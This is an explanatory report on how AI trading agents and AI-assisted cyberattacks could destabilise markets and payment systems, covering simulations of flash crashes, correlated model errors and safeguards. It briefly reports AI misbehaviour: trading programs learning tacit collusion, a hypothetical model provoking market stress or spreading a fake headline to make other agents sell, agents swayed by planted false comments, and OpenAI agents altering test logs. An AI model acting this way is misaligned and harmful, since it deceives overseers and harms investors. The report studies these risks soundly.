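Waddell & Reed could have stopped selling when prices collapsed, but a trader with large debts may have to keep selling. Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100 and owes 80, so its equity (assets minus debt) is 20. Its lenders limit its assets to five times its equity. If prices fall by 5%, the fund's assets are worth 95 and its equity is 15, so it can hold only 75 in assets. It must sell 20 and use the money to repay debt.

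If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.1%, selling 20 lowers it by another 2%. The fund loses 1.5 on its remaining 75 and has to sell 6 more, which lowers the price by a further 0.6%. The next fall is about 0.16%, and later falls are smaller still, so the initial fall of 5% grows to a total of about 7.7%.

Ten such funds in the same market do far more than ten times the damage. Each must sell 20 after the first fall, as before, but together they sell 200, which lowers the price by 20%. Each fund then loses 15, all its remaining equity. The funds must now sell their remaining 600 units, which lowers the price by another 60%. In practice the price would fall as they sold, so they would not raise enough to repay their lenders.

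| Number of funds | First fall | Second fall | Third fall | Fourth fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 5% | 6% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 5% | 20% | 60% | nothing left to sell |

The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Call a fund's assets A and its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, L. When prices fall by a fraction r, the fund loses A × r of equity, so the assets it may hold shrink by L × A × r. The fall itself has already removed A × r, and the fund must sell the difference, (L − 1) × A × r. If each unit sold lowers the price by a fraction k, the next fall is larger than the last when

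k × (L − 1) × A, summed over all the funds, is greater than 1.

For one fund the product is 0.001 × 4 × 100 = 0.4, and for ten it is 4. For three funds it starts at 1.2, so the second fall is larger than the first. By then the funds have sold so much that the product drops below 1, and the falls shrink. A regulator who examined any one of these funds alone would find nothing alarming, because the danger depends on how many others hold the same assets and follow the same rule. The arithmetic is the same whether people, simple programs or AI agents make the trades.

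The example treats k as fixed, which is too optimistic for a crash. Price impact rises as buyers leave, and on 6 May 2010 more than 99% of E-mini buy orders disappeared in less than a day. So a market could start well below the threshold and cross it while the funds were selling. The example also leaves out new buyers attracted by low prices, who can stop the loop at any point if they have the money and trust the prices.

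### Why most flash crashes reverse

New buyers usually arrive, because a flash crash rarely changes what the companies are worth. In the theory that Kirilenko and colleagues draw on, dealers keep their holdings small because standing ready to trade is expensive. A sudden rush of selling exceeds what they can hold, so the price drops until someone is willing to take the risk. When the rush ends, the price can rise again. Price moves caused by news hoaxes reverse because someone denies the story.

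Small breakdowns of this kind are common. According to the AI Incident Database, the economists Gao and Mizrach looked for sudden failures in the quality of US share trading between 1993 and 2011 and found some every year. The number in 2010 was not unusual. Most of these episodes are now forgotten, which suggests few did lasting harm.

Leverage and defaults can make a crash last. A fund that has sold at the bottom to repay its debts gains nothing when prices recover, and a bankrupt fund can't come back as a buyer. Its lenders may then demand repayment from healthier borrowers, who have to sell in turn. In 2008 losses on American mortgages spread this way among heavily indebted banks, and US share prices took years to return to their earlier peak. Knight came close to a smaller version of this, because its loss would have bankrupted it without new investors, even though its mistakes changed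 nothing about the companies whose shares it traded.

A crash can also last if traders stop believing the data. An investor who saw Accenture at one cent had to decide whether the price was a bargain or an error, and could reasonably wait. The Associated Press could correct the record within minutes in 2013 because it still had channels that people trusted. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the false tweet never appeared on the agency's news wire, which media outlets around the world use as a source. If the hackers had also controlled the wire, they could have kept people believing the story for longer, and traders would have had trouble telling a real denial from another fake.

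## What changes when many traders are general AI models?

The trading programs that went wrong in 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules and could not read the news. An AI agent built on a large language model can read that a company is in trouble and sell its shares without asking anyone. If thousands of investors rely on the same few models, their agents may all sell after reading the same report. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that when the International Monetary Fund asked people in the industry about generative AI in capital markets, they named herding and market concentration as the top risks.

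### How many AI agents are trading

In May 2026 Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information, and more than 150,000 by late September, according to Robinhood (2026). That is about one for every 200 customers.

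On 29 September Robinhood announced agents inside its app that customers can instruct in plain English. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that all of its roughly 29 million customers would get access that week and could choose among a few models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But in its announcement, Robinhood promised the agents only "soon" and only to eligible US customers. Roberts also writes that agents make nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform, but Robinhood's figure counts every use of its tools. That presumably includes price lookups, so the number of trades is probably far lower.

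An agent can spend only the money in its own separate account, and the customer has to approve each trade unless they turn off this requirement. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let customers connect agents.

Professional traders have used simpler kinds of AI for years. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that trading algorithms based on machine learning account for 60 to 70% of US share trading volume. Few of these are likely to be general models that decide for themselves what to buy. In April 2025 the Bank of England found that trading firms commonly used established techniques to improve their predictions, but autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread.

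Politicians and regulators have started to ask what would happen if many traders were general AI models. In June 2026 two Democrats in the US House of Representatives, Foster and Sherman (2026), warned the SEC that agents with similar training might make correlated trades and worsen market stress. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is simulating AI agents in financial markets, with a focus on herding.

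### Why the errors of many models don't cancel out

Market prices can be more accurate than individual traders' estimates if the traders' mistakes are unrelated, because one trader's foolish purchase offsets another's foolish sale. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' mistakes are unrelated.

They split each agent's order into two parts. One part responds to the gap between a share's price and its true value, so an agent that sees a share worth $120 trading at $100 should buy. The other part responds to everything else, such as a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. This second part can be called the agent's error, although some of it may be sensible.

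Suppose there are N agents. Each agent's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely it scatters, and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of the errors contains N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², two for each pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average error) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

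As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero but ρσ² stays the same, so adding agents cannot reduce the total below ρσ².

Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The average error of ten such agents would therefore have a variance of 0.011/10 + 0.010, or about 0.011, compared with about 0.002 for ten independent agents. Even with a million correlated agents, the variance would be about 0.010, roughly the same as with two independent ones.

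These figures come from seven language models that each answered 64 market scenarios five times. Ross and colleagues compared the errors of all 21 possible pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning had more strongly correlated errors. Being made by the same company had no significant effect on the correlation. A bank regulator who told firms to buy their AI from different suppliers might therefore gain less variety than expected.

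The trend with capability is less certain than the floor, because one unusual model could affect six of the 21 pairs. Ross and colleagues don't know what causes the trend. Capable models may pick up the same patterns because companies train them on overlapping data, or training on people's preferences may push them towards the same answers.

Correlated trading can also make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single stock whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. The higher the proportion of language models, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When only language models traded, the average gap ranged from $1.33 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to $2.10 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three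 models tested but did worst because it placed the most cautious orders.

The benefit disappeared in another version, where every agent received eight comments in each round, all falsely claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and value rose to between five and seven times the level that noise traders alone produced. When the comments were mixed and vague, every order had pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders did, compared with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Sonnet's.

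This was a harsh test. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the result reflects obedience. The agents also had only the displayed estimate to weigh against eight unanimous comments. People in that position might have sold too, but the experiment had no human traders for comparison, and Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times. The direction of the effect is still clear. Adding language models made the price more accurate when their information was sound and less accurate when it was false.

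### Why some AI investors flee a sound fund

Anand and colleagues studied a case in which investors' expectations of one another matter as much as the facts. Their article summarises a longer paper, *Ex Machina*, about an investment fund whose investors can ask for their money back. An investor who withdraws gets a small but certain payment, while one who stays earns more if the fund survives and may get nothing if it fails.

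A very weak fund fails whatever its investors do, and a strong one survives even if they all leave. Whether a fund in between survives depends on its investors. Each investor has reason to stay if the others stay and to leave if the others leave, as in a bank run.

The researchers replaced the investors with two kinds of AI. One was Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A Q-learning program estimates what each action is worth, adjusts the estimate after each result, and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. In the simulations, all of the Q-learning investors redeemed even when the fund was strong enough that they had no reason to.

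For example, suppose staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, while redeeming always pays 1. Staying is then worth 1.8 on average. If a program moves its estimate halfway towards each new result, a single failure will cut that estimate from 1.8 to 0.9. Redeeming then looks better, and a program that has stopped experimenting will never learn that staying usually pays more. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either.

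The other investors were language models, which did not learn from repeated losses and never redeemed when the fund was strong. When the fund was in the middle range, some redeemed and others stayed, although they were identical models with the same instructions. The researchers used another language model to classify the investors' written reasoning. Some investors had predicted that the rest would stay, and others had predicted that the rest would leave. Economic theory allows both outcomes, and nothing in the prompt favoured either.

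The split largely disappeared when each language model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. The language models' predictions converged, and they took the same action. The Q-learning investors ignored the new information.

Together with Ross and colleagues' results, this suggests that language models act alike only when the text they are given points to an answer. The models did not abandon a healthy fund, which is reassuring, but nobody in this experiment gave them false news about it.

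### A fake headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested how language models respond to false news. They first asked three inexpensive models what to do with a holding of 300 shares in 108 scenarios, which varied the share, its recent price movement and the holding's profit or loss. Half of the scenarios included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the report, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of those cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

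The models' responses differed more when Wang and Saxena replayed real hoaxes. All three always sold on the fake Emulex press release of 2000, but only DeepSeek and Gemini almost always sold on the false Associated Press tweet of 2013. Luna nearly always held and usually replied that the news needed confirmation.

Gemini's response depended on whether the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did. With his name included, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and mostly identified the text as the 2013 hack or a hoax. When Wang and Saxena changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini had apparently memorised the old hoax and had not evaluated whether the claim was plausible. A test built from famous hoaxes could therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

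Wang and Saxena then used these answers to drive hundreds of agents in a simulated market, which traded a single stock with a true value of $100 for an hour. Value traders bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, which is how long a popular open-source trading agent takes to reason through one.

Without any agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 200 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash in 92% of runs. Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents used. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average and recovered within minutes.

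The speed of the selling mattered more than its size. In this market, value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. A trader who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price must fall by about $2.50 before value traders buy that quickly. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%. The 400 agents also own 120,000 shares in total, but nearly all of them sell within four minutes, or about 470 shares a second, and the price must fall by almost $6 before value traders match that rate. Liquidity also drops as the price swings, and several agents sometimes sell at the same moment. These two effects probably account for most of the remaining fall.

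In a separate test with no attacker or fake news, an outside trader sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. The sale alone lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as the Dow fell in the 2010 flash crash. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell 17.3%, because this model often sells when the price has dropped sharply and its own position is losing money. With Gemini agents, which sometimes buy after a fall, the price fell only 10.8%. Luna agents made no difference because they never traded on price movements alone.

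Luna's steady behavior depended on its instructions. Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor personalities, including a momentum trader who follows the trend. The Luna agents with that personality sold as the market fell, and the crash deepened to 12.7%. A broker could therefore choose a steady model for its customers and still see it worsen a crash if many of them told it to follow trends.

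### Which controls worked

Wang and Saxena tested three controls on these agents. An automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. A second-source rule prevents an agent from acting on a headline until another source has confirmed it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. Its middle column shows the slower sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes.

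| Controls | Fake headline | Slow outside sale | Fast outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze was the best single control because it responded to the fall in price, whatever the cause, and did not have to wait for a language model to finish reasoning. Faster models would not replace it. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fast outside sale caused a fall of 35.9%.

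The agents' ordinary trading can also set off the freeze unnecessarily. Without any shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times in an hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Setting it to tolerate larger price moves reduced these false alarms with little loss of protection.

The loss limit works only if it makes the agent stop. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with stop-loss orders at the same 3% threshold, so that the agents sold instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and they sold too, much as indebted funds do when their lenders force them to.

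The second-source rule prevented the headline crash completely, but only because no second source repeated the false report. When the check wrongly passed the headline for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed. Checking where a story came from might not help much either, because the real hoaxes in the test had spread through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, most of which would have looked legitimate.

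Making the agents less alike did not reliably prevent crashes. With 400 agents, a mixture of all three models still crashed the market in every run, as Ross and colleagues' work on suppliers would suggest. Varying the agents' timing prevented more crashes. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of headline runs, but 600 agents still did so in 97%.

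US exchanges pause trading in an individual share when its price moves too far from its average over the past five minutes. This pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents, because the agents sold slowly enough to drag the average down as well. It did start in the fast outside sale, where it limited the fall to 12.9% with 400 DeepSeek agents.

Few published designs include the controls that worked. Wang and Saxena examined 15 trading agents from academic papers and found that none had a way to halt trading independently of the language model. Seven of the agents had public code, and none of those seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes, and a broker that turned one into a product would still have to apply its own checks to the orders.

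### From the simulation to a real market

The simulated stock is thinly traded, so 400 agents holding $30,000 of it each can crash it by selling $12 million. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, if they all traded the same stock on the decisions of one model. That condition is very hard to meet, because customers own different stocks and probably few would entrust an agent with $30,000 of a single one.

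Today's retail agents could plausibly disrupt the shares of a small company but not the S&P 500. To match the $4.1 billion order that helped start the 2010 crash, about 137,000 agents would have to sell $30,000 each. That is nearly as many agents as Robinhood's customers had in September. Their ability to move the whole market could grow quickly, since the number of accounts more than doubled in under three months.

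Robinhood's approval setting would also break up a wave of selling, because some customers would respond late and others would refuse. But the company plans to let agents repeat a strategy around the clock, and customers who want that have a good reason to switch approval off.

The simulations leave out things that could make a real crash milder or worse. Wang and Saxena's value traders know exactly what the share is worth and never run out of money, so the price is bound to recover. None of the simulated investors has borrowed money, so none can go bankrupt and cause a lender to fail. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how a flash crash could start, but almost none about whether it would become a lasting financial crisis. In a real market, professional traders would also learn to expect the agents' overselling and buy from them sooner, so the price would fall less.

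Most of Wang and Saxena's agents drew on a table of answers the models had given earlier. To check whether this shortcut had produced the result, they let Luna make each decision live during the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, as often as before.

Research on trading agents often leaves out basic features of a market. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems that researchers had tested by letting them trade in historical data, simulations, benchmarks or live markets. Only 47 of the 80 studies reported trading costs. These costs can turn an apparent profit into a loss, so the literature is a poor guide to how many investors will still use such agents in a few years.

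### Learning to collude or to cause a crash

AI traders could also harm a market by learning a strategy that profits them at others' expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a few traders who receive information about an asset's true value before the rest of the market. If they all trade heavily on it, the price quickly moves to the true value and little profit remains. They would earn more in total if each traded less, but any one of them could then gain by trading more than the others.

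People usually need to communicate to keep such an arrangement going. Dou and colleagues used Q-learning programs that could not communicate and had no information about who else was trading. The programs still learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition.

When there was little random trading, the programs did this by responding to the previous price. A moderate price movement indicated that everyone had traded gently, so they continued to trade gently. After a large movement, they all traded aggressively for a while, which in effect punished any program that had traded aggressively first. Each program had learned only which action earned the most after a given price, without working out a plan.

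When random trading was heavy, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still ended up trading gently. An unlucky aggressive order lost a lot of money, so the program lowered its estimate of the profit from aggressive trading and rarely tried it again. This closely resembles the hot stove effect in Anand and colleagues' fund, except that here the mistake increased the programs' profits. Dou and colleagues call it collusion through "artificial stupidity".

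Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the programs had neither an agreement nor any intent. This matters in court, because competition law mostly depends on evidence of communication or shared intent, but other investors trade at worse prices either way. Dou and colleagues find that such behaviour harms liquidity and makes prices less accurate. That could leave fewer buyers when a shock arrived, though it would not itself crash a market.

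The Bank of England has raised a more dangerous possibility, that a trading model might learn that it earns more when markets are under stress and then act to make stress more likely. Its managers might not want this or even know about it. No experiment described here shows an AI doing this. Dou and colleagues' work supports one part of the idea, that trial and error can lead a program to a profitable strategy nobody chose. The language models in Anand and colleagues' fund did not learn from their profits and losses, so the danger would be greater with reinforcement learning, or with a language model that a firm had trained to maximise trading profit.

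Such a model would still need a way to move prices. Selling enough shares to start a crash is expensive, judging by the 2010 order, but a fake headline like Wang and Saxena's might move prices for less money. An attacker could bet that a share will fall, publish one false report and let other people's agents do the selling. An AI with a trading account and a way to publish could do the same, without breaking into any of those agents.

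## Could an AI-driven cyberattack stop banks and payments?

A cyberattack that stopped payments could do more lasting damage than a flash crash. Banks can usually still pay one another in a flash crash, which is one reason prices can recover within minutes. If payments stopped, employers could not pay wages, and a bank with sound loans could run out of cash by the evening. No cyberattack has yet stopped payments across a whole financial system, but in 2026 several financial authorities warned that AI makes such an attack more likely.

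### How an outage becomes a financial crisis

Banks settle large payments with reserves, which are deposits they hold at the central bank. A bank can pay out more in a day than it holds in reserves because other banks are paying it at the same time.

Suppose banks A, B and C each start the day with 10 in reserves. A owes 100 to B, B owes 100 to C, and C owes 100 to A. On a normal day the same reserves go round the circle many times and everyone gets paid. But suppose an attack leaves A able to receive payments but unable to send any. B sends its 10 to C, and C, which now has 20, sends it all to A. The banks have made only 30 of the planned 300 in payments, and all the reserves are stuck in A's account. B and C can't pay the rest of what they owe, even though the attack didn't affect their computers.

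The banks' reactions can make the shortage worse. A bank that doesn't receive money it expected may hold back its own payments to save cash, which leaves other banks with even less. Depositors may also withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve (2022) warns that uncertainty about a cyberattack can cause runs on the victim's competitors or on unaffected parts of its own business. It compares this to the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, when drivers rushed to petrol stations and made the fuel shortage much worse.

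Digital banking lets deposits move at extraordinary speed, according to *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. A bank that has to repay depositors quickly may sell bonds or shares at whatever price it can get, so the outage can add to the forced selling that prolongs a market crash.

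### The loss of one large bank

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System: A Pre-Mortem Analysis* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates how far such a shortage would spread in the United States. It uses records of Fedwire, the central bank's system for large payments. For each of the five most active banks in turn, it assumes that the bank can receive payments for a day but not send them, while the other banks make the same payments they made in reality. It counts a bank as impaired if the bank ends the day with far lower reserves than usual.

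On average, the loss of one bank's payments impaired other banks holding 38% of the remaining assets in the network. When the economists also let banks hoard cash in response, the payments not made totaled more than 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. They found that trouble starting at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could impair a significant part of the system.

An impaired bank in this study is short of cash but hasn't necessarily failed. It could borrow from another bank or the central bank, but the simulation leaves out such loans. The 38% is therefore a better indication of how widely banks might need emergency loans than of how many would collapse.

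Emergency lending worked in a very similar case in November 1985. A software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to buyers, while it still had to pay for the bonds coming in. The New York Fed lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the bank repaired the fault. But the fault was accidental and confined to one bank, and the Fed had little reason to doubt what the bank owned.

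### Why false records are harder to repair

After an ordinary outage, staff can restore the last good copy of the bank's records and then process the payments that piled up. If an intruder has been changing the records, staff first have to work out when the changes began, because every backup made since then may contain them.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, and an intruder alters 100 of them each day. After 30 days, only 3,000 of 30 million payments are false, but if the bank restores its last clean backup, it also loses the records of 29,997,000 genuine payments. Many of these went to customers of other banks, who may have spent the money. The bank has to compare its records with everyone else's, and until it finishes, nobody can be sure what the bank owns or owes.

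Other banks might refuse to lend to it even after its computers were running again. The central bank would have a harder decision than in 1985. It normally lends against collateral to banks it believes are solvent, and it would need the bank's records to judge both the collateral and the bank's solvency. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, therefore treats completing unfinished work and reconciling the results as part of recovery.

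Some of OpenAI's agents altered the logs of a test. Falsifying a bank's accounts unnoticed would be much harder, because other banks and the central bank keep their own records of many of the same payments. A customer's balance would be easier to falsify, since the bank may hold the only complete record of it.

### Where finance depends on a few systems

An attacker could do more damage through a system that many banks share than through any single bank.

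| System | What it does | What a failure could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Large-value payment system, such as Fedwire | Moves reserves between banks | Payments between banks, including payments for securities |
| Messaging network, such as Swift | Carries payment instructions between banks | Many cross-border payments |
| Clearing house | Stands between buyers and sellers and collects collateral | Trading in the markets it serves |
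| Securities depository | Records who owns shares and bonds | Delivery of securities, and loans secured on them |
| Cloud provider | Rents out computers and storage | Apps, card payments and internal systems at several banks |
| Shared software | Runs or protects computers at thousands of firms | Every computer with the same fault |

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) singles out payment, clearing and settlement systems as especially vulnerable because they are hard to replace. A customer whose bank is down can often use another bank, but a market may have only one clearing house.

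Cloud providers and shared software can cause outages at many banks at once. If ten banks each have a 1% chance of an outage on a given day, and their outages are unrelated, the chance that three or more have an outage on the same day is about 1 in 8,800. If half of each bank's risk instead comes from one supplier whose failure stops them all, each bank still has a 1% chance of an outage, but the chance that at least three go down together rises to about 1 in 200.

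Regulators have trouble listing these connections. EU financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB notes that some firms are exempt and that the registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers. A small piece of free software deep inside several banks' systems may not appear in any register.

### Three disruptions that stayed contained

In February 2016, hackers broke into Bangladesh's central bank and used its Swift connection to order 35 transfers, totaling almost $1 billion, from its account at the New York Fed. The New York Fed carried out five, worth $101 million, and held back the rest for checks. A spelling mistake helped a bank stop one of the five, worth $20 million, but the other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The hackers had interfered with the software that printed confirmations, so the central bank's staff were slow to notice.

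The theft shows that an intruder can learn to produce payments that look genuine. It also shows why such attacks tend to stay contained. The thieves needed the payment system to keep working to collect their money. The loss fell on one account holder that could absorb it, and other banks had no reason to stop paying one another.

The attack on a US unit of the Chinese bank ICBC in November 2023 came closer to the New York Fed's simulation. The unit settled trades in US government bonds for other firms. Criminals infected its computers with ransomware, which makes data unusable until the victim pays, and the unit had to disconnect from the settlement system. It temporarily owed $9 billion, many times its own capital, to BNY Mellon, the bank that settled its trades. Its parent company sent it money, and a messenger reportedly carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick.

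ICBC's unit was a small part of the market, its parent was one of the largest banks in the world, and clients could move their trades to other firms. If an attack stopped Fedwire, a messenger with a USB stick could not replace it. The rescue also depended on people trusting the data on the stick, and they might not have trusted it if the attackers had been altering trades for weeks.

The largest of the three disruptions was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America, more than $5 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes and explained how to repair the machines. The main stock exchanges kept trading, and the update had not changed any financial records. An attacker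 would have tried to hide the cause and might have struck again during the repairs.

The FSB's speech describes a later failure at Google Cloud in London that disrupted services at Revolut, a digital bank, and several other institutions. Revolut's app, card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals were all affected. Like the CrowdStrike outage, this supports the claim that a failure at one supplier can stop several banks at once. Neither case shows what would happen if such an outage lasted a week.

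### What the authorities say

In June 2026 the ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated", set in March, to "severe", according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It also adopted a formal warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), which it published on 7 July.

The ESRB's main argument is that AI will leave banks less time to fix software flaws. Researchers who find a serious flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but the ESRB expects AI to do it in minutes or hours. The fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. A bank that spends a week testing the fix is exposed for that week, but installing it untested may cause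 an outage, as CrowdStrike's update did.

Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the same problem in a letter dated 28 August. FSB (2026) summarises his view that cyber risk is the "most immediate concern" about advanced AI. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports that the letter also says many countries have no procedures for managing the release of advanced AI models. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Bailey wants financial firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", or machines with nothing installed.

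The letter links this danger to the rise in borrowed money in bond and share markets. Bailey warns that a large shock, or several at once, could expose many weaknesses together. A payment outage that banks could survive in a calm week might force funds to sell assets if they were already short of cash.

Other central bankers have made similar statements. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned in July that if attackers' abilities suddenly improved, the consequences could reach far beyond one institution. The same month, the Bank of England said that AI would improve cyber defence but also make attacks more sophisticated, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). In November Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), called cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest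 immediate concern for global finance (reported in EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance*, 2026). On 4 December the Greek news site iefimerida.gr reported another ESRB warning of a "triple shock" to European finance, with cyberattacks and AI among the causes (*Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα*, 2026).

These warnings are less convincing together than their number suggests, because they draw on much of the same evidence and Bailey leads two of the institutions involved. The ESRB's note relies partly on AISI's simulated company network, which is easier to attack than a real one, and the note says that data on real-world use are limited.

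ECB supervisors found cyber and technology weaknesses at 92% of the lenders they reviewed and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. These findings suggest that many banks have little room to speed up repairs. They don't mean that an attacker could shut down 92% of banks, since supervisors look for faults.

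The ESRB also wrote three hypothetical scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In one, criminals use AI to attack small banks and cryptocurrency firms. Customers move their deposits to larger banks and one bank has to be wound up, but the system as a whole keeps working. In another, foreign intelligence services spy on large banks for months without stopping any payments.

Only the third scenario ends in a systemic crisis. In it, a hostile state attacks payment and clearing systems all at once, spreads false information to frighten the public, and leaks its AI model so that criminals join in. The scenario illustrates how a crisis might unfold, but it isn't evidence that one would, because the ESRB assumes that the backup systems cannot cope, and whether they could is the main uncertainty.

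### Does the lack of a past crisis show that finance is safe?

Banks have faced cyberattacks for decades without a systemic crisis, and the ESRB agrees that most affected only one institution. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw in autumn 2026 were also familiar types, and banks that already resist such attacks may continue to do so when the attacks become cheaper.

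The ESRB argues that this record depended on conditions that AI is changing. Advanced attacks were expensive, rarely succeeded, and seldom happened at the same time. By making attacks cheaper, AI could remove all three protections. This is a good reason not to treat the past as a guarantee, although nobody has measured how much each condition contributed.

Attackers' motives may have protected banks as much as the cost of an attack has. Criminals usually want the payment system to work, and a powerful state that attacked it would damage its own trade and might provoke a war. Lower costs do not change these incentives, but they make attacks possible for smaller groups with less to lose. Motives offer even less protection against an AI that causes damage as a by-product, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

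Defenders can use AI too. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, says AI could be one of the financial sector's most powerful defensive tools, according to City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*. Banks can use it to examine their own code before an attacker sees it, and once they remove a flaw, no later attacker can exploit it. The ESRB expects AI to help defence more than attack in the long run.

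Defenders do not always have the same tools at the same time. The Express Tribune (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern* that the US government at one point restricted Anthropic's Mythos model to US nationals, and the ESRB notes that European institutions lost access as a result. Even with access, a bank still has to wait for its suppliers, test each fix and keep its services running, while an attacker has none of these constraints and needs only one exploitable flaw.

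It is therefore plausible that defenders will catch up over several years, but banks cannot count on this in the next one or two. During that time, an outage of a few days at one bank or supplier is much more likely than a halt to the whole system, because central banks can lend to banks that are solvent but short of cash. Central banks would have far more trouble if attackers had corrupted the records at several large banks, because they could not quickly tell which banks were still solvent.

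## Which safeguards could stop a financial collapse in time?

A broker can block a dangerous order, and an exchange can pause trading. If the crisis still grows, a central bank can make emergency loans. Each of these safeguards helps against a general AI only if it acts faster than the harm spreads and works without the AI's cooperation.

### Limits inside the firm

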